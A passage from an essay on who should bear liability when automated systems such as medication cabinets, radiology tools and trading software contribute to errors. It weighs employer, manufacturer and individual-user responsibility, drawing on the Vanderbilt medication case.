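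Employers and designers can often prevent the same error for many users at once. Omnicell, for example, could have protected every hospital that used its cabinets by switching on the five-letter search by default. A hospital controls how many scans a radiologist reads in a day, and a broker decides whether its system blocks a $444 billion order or just adds another line to a list of warnings. Large organisations can also insure against the cost of errors. Simmons & Simmons expected insurers to set standards for testing AI as a condition of cover, which would give firms a financial reason to test before anyone was hurt.

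The main objection to holding manufacturers liable without proof of carelessness is that they don't control how people use their products. A manufacturer can't make a hospital install barcode scanners or keep enough staff to use the software safely. If it had to pay for every harmful outcome, it would raise its prices or avoid small hospitals, and some patients would lose access to a tool that helps more people than it harms. This kind of liability is easier to justify when the harm comes from a defect in the product than when it comes from a hospital's bad decision about staffing.

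The employer looks like the best first place for an injured patient or customer to seek payment, because it chooses the system, sets the working conditions and can recover part of the cost from the manufacturer if the product was defective. To make this work, before installation, while it can still choose another supplier, a hospital should settle in its contract who keeps the old software versions, who pays for an investigation and how far the manufacturer's liability is limited.

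Individual users should face personal penalties only for conduct that fails the substitution test, such as knowingly ignoring a clear danger or skipping a basic check that colleagues would have made under the same pressure. Under this rule, the nurse in the Vanderbilt case would still be answerable for walking away from a patient she thought she had just sedated, but the hospital would have to answer for a cabinet that released a paralysing drug after she typed two letters.
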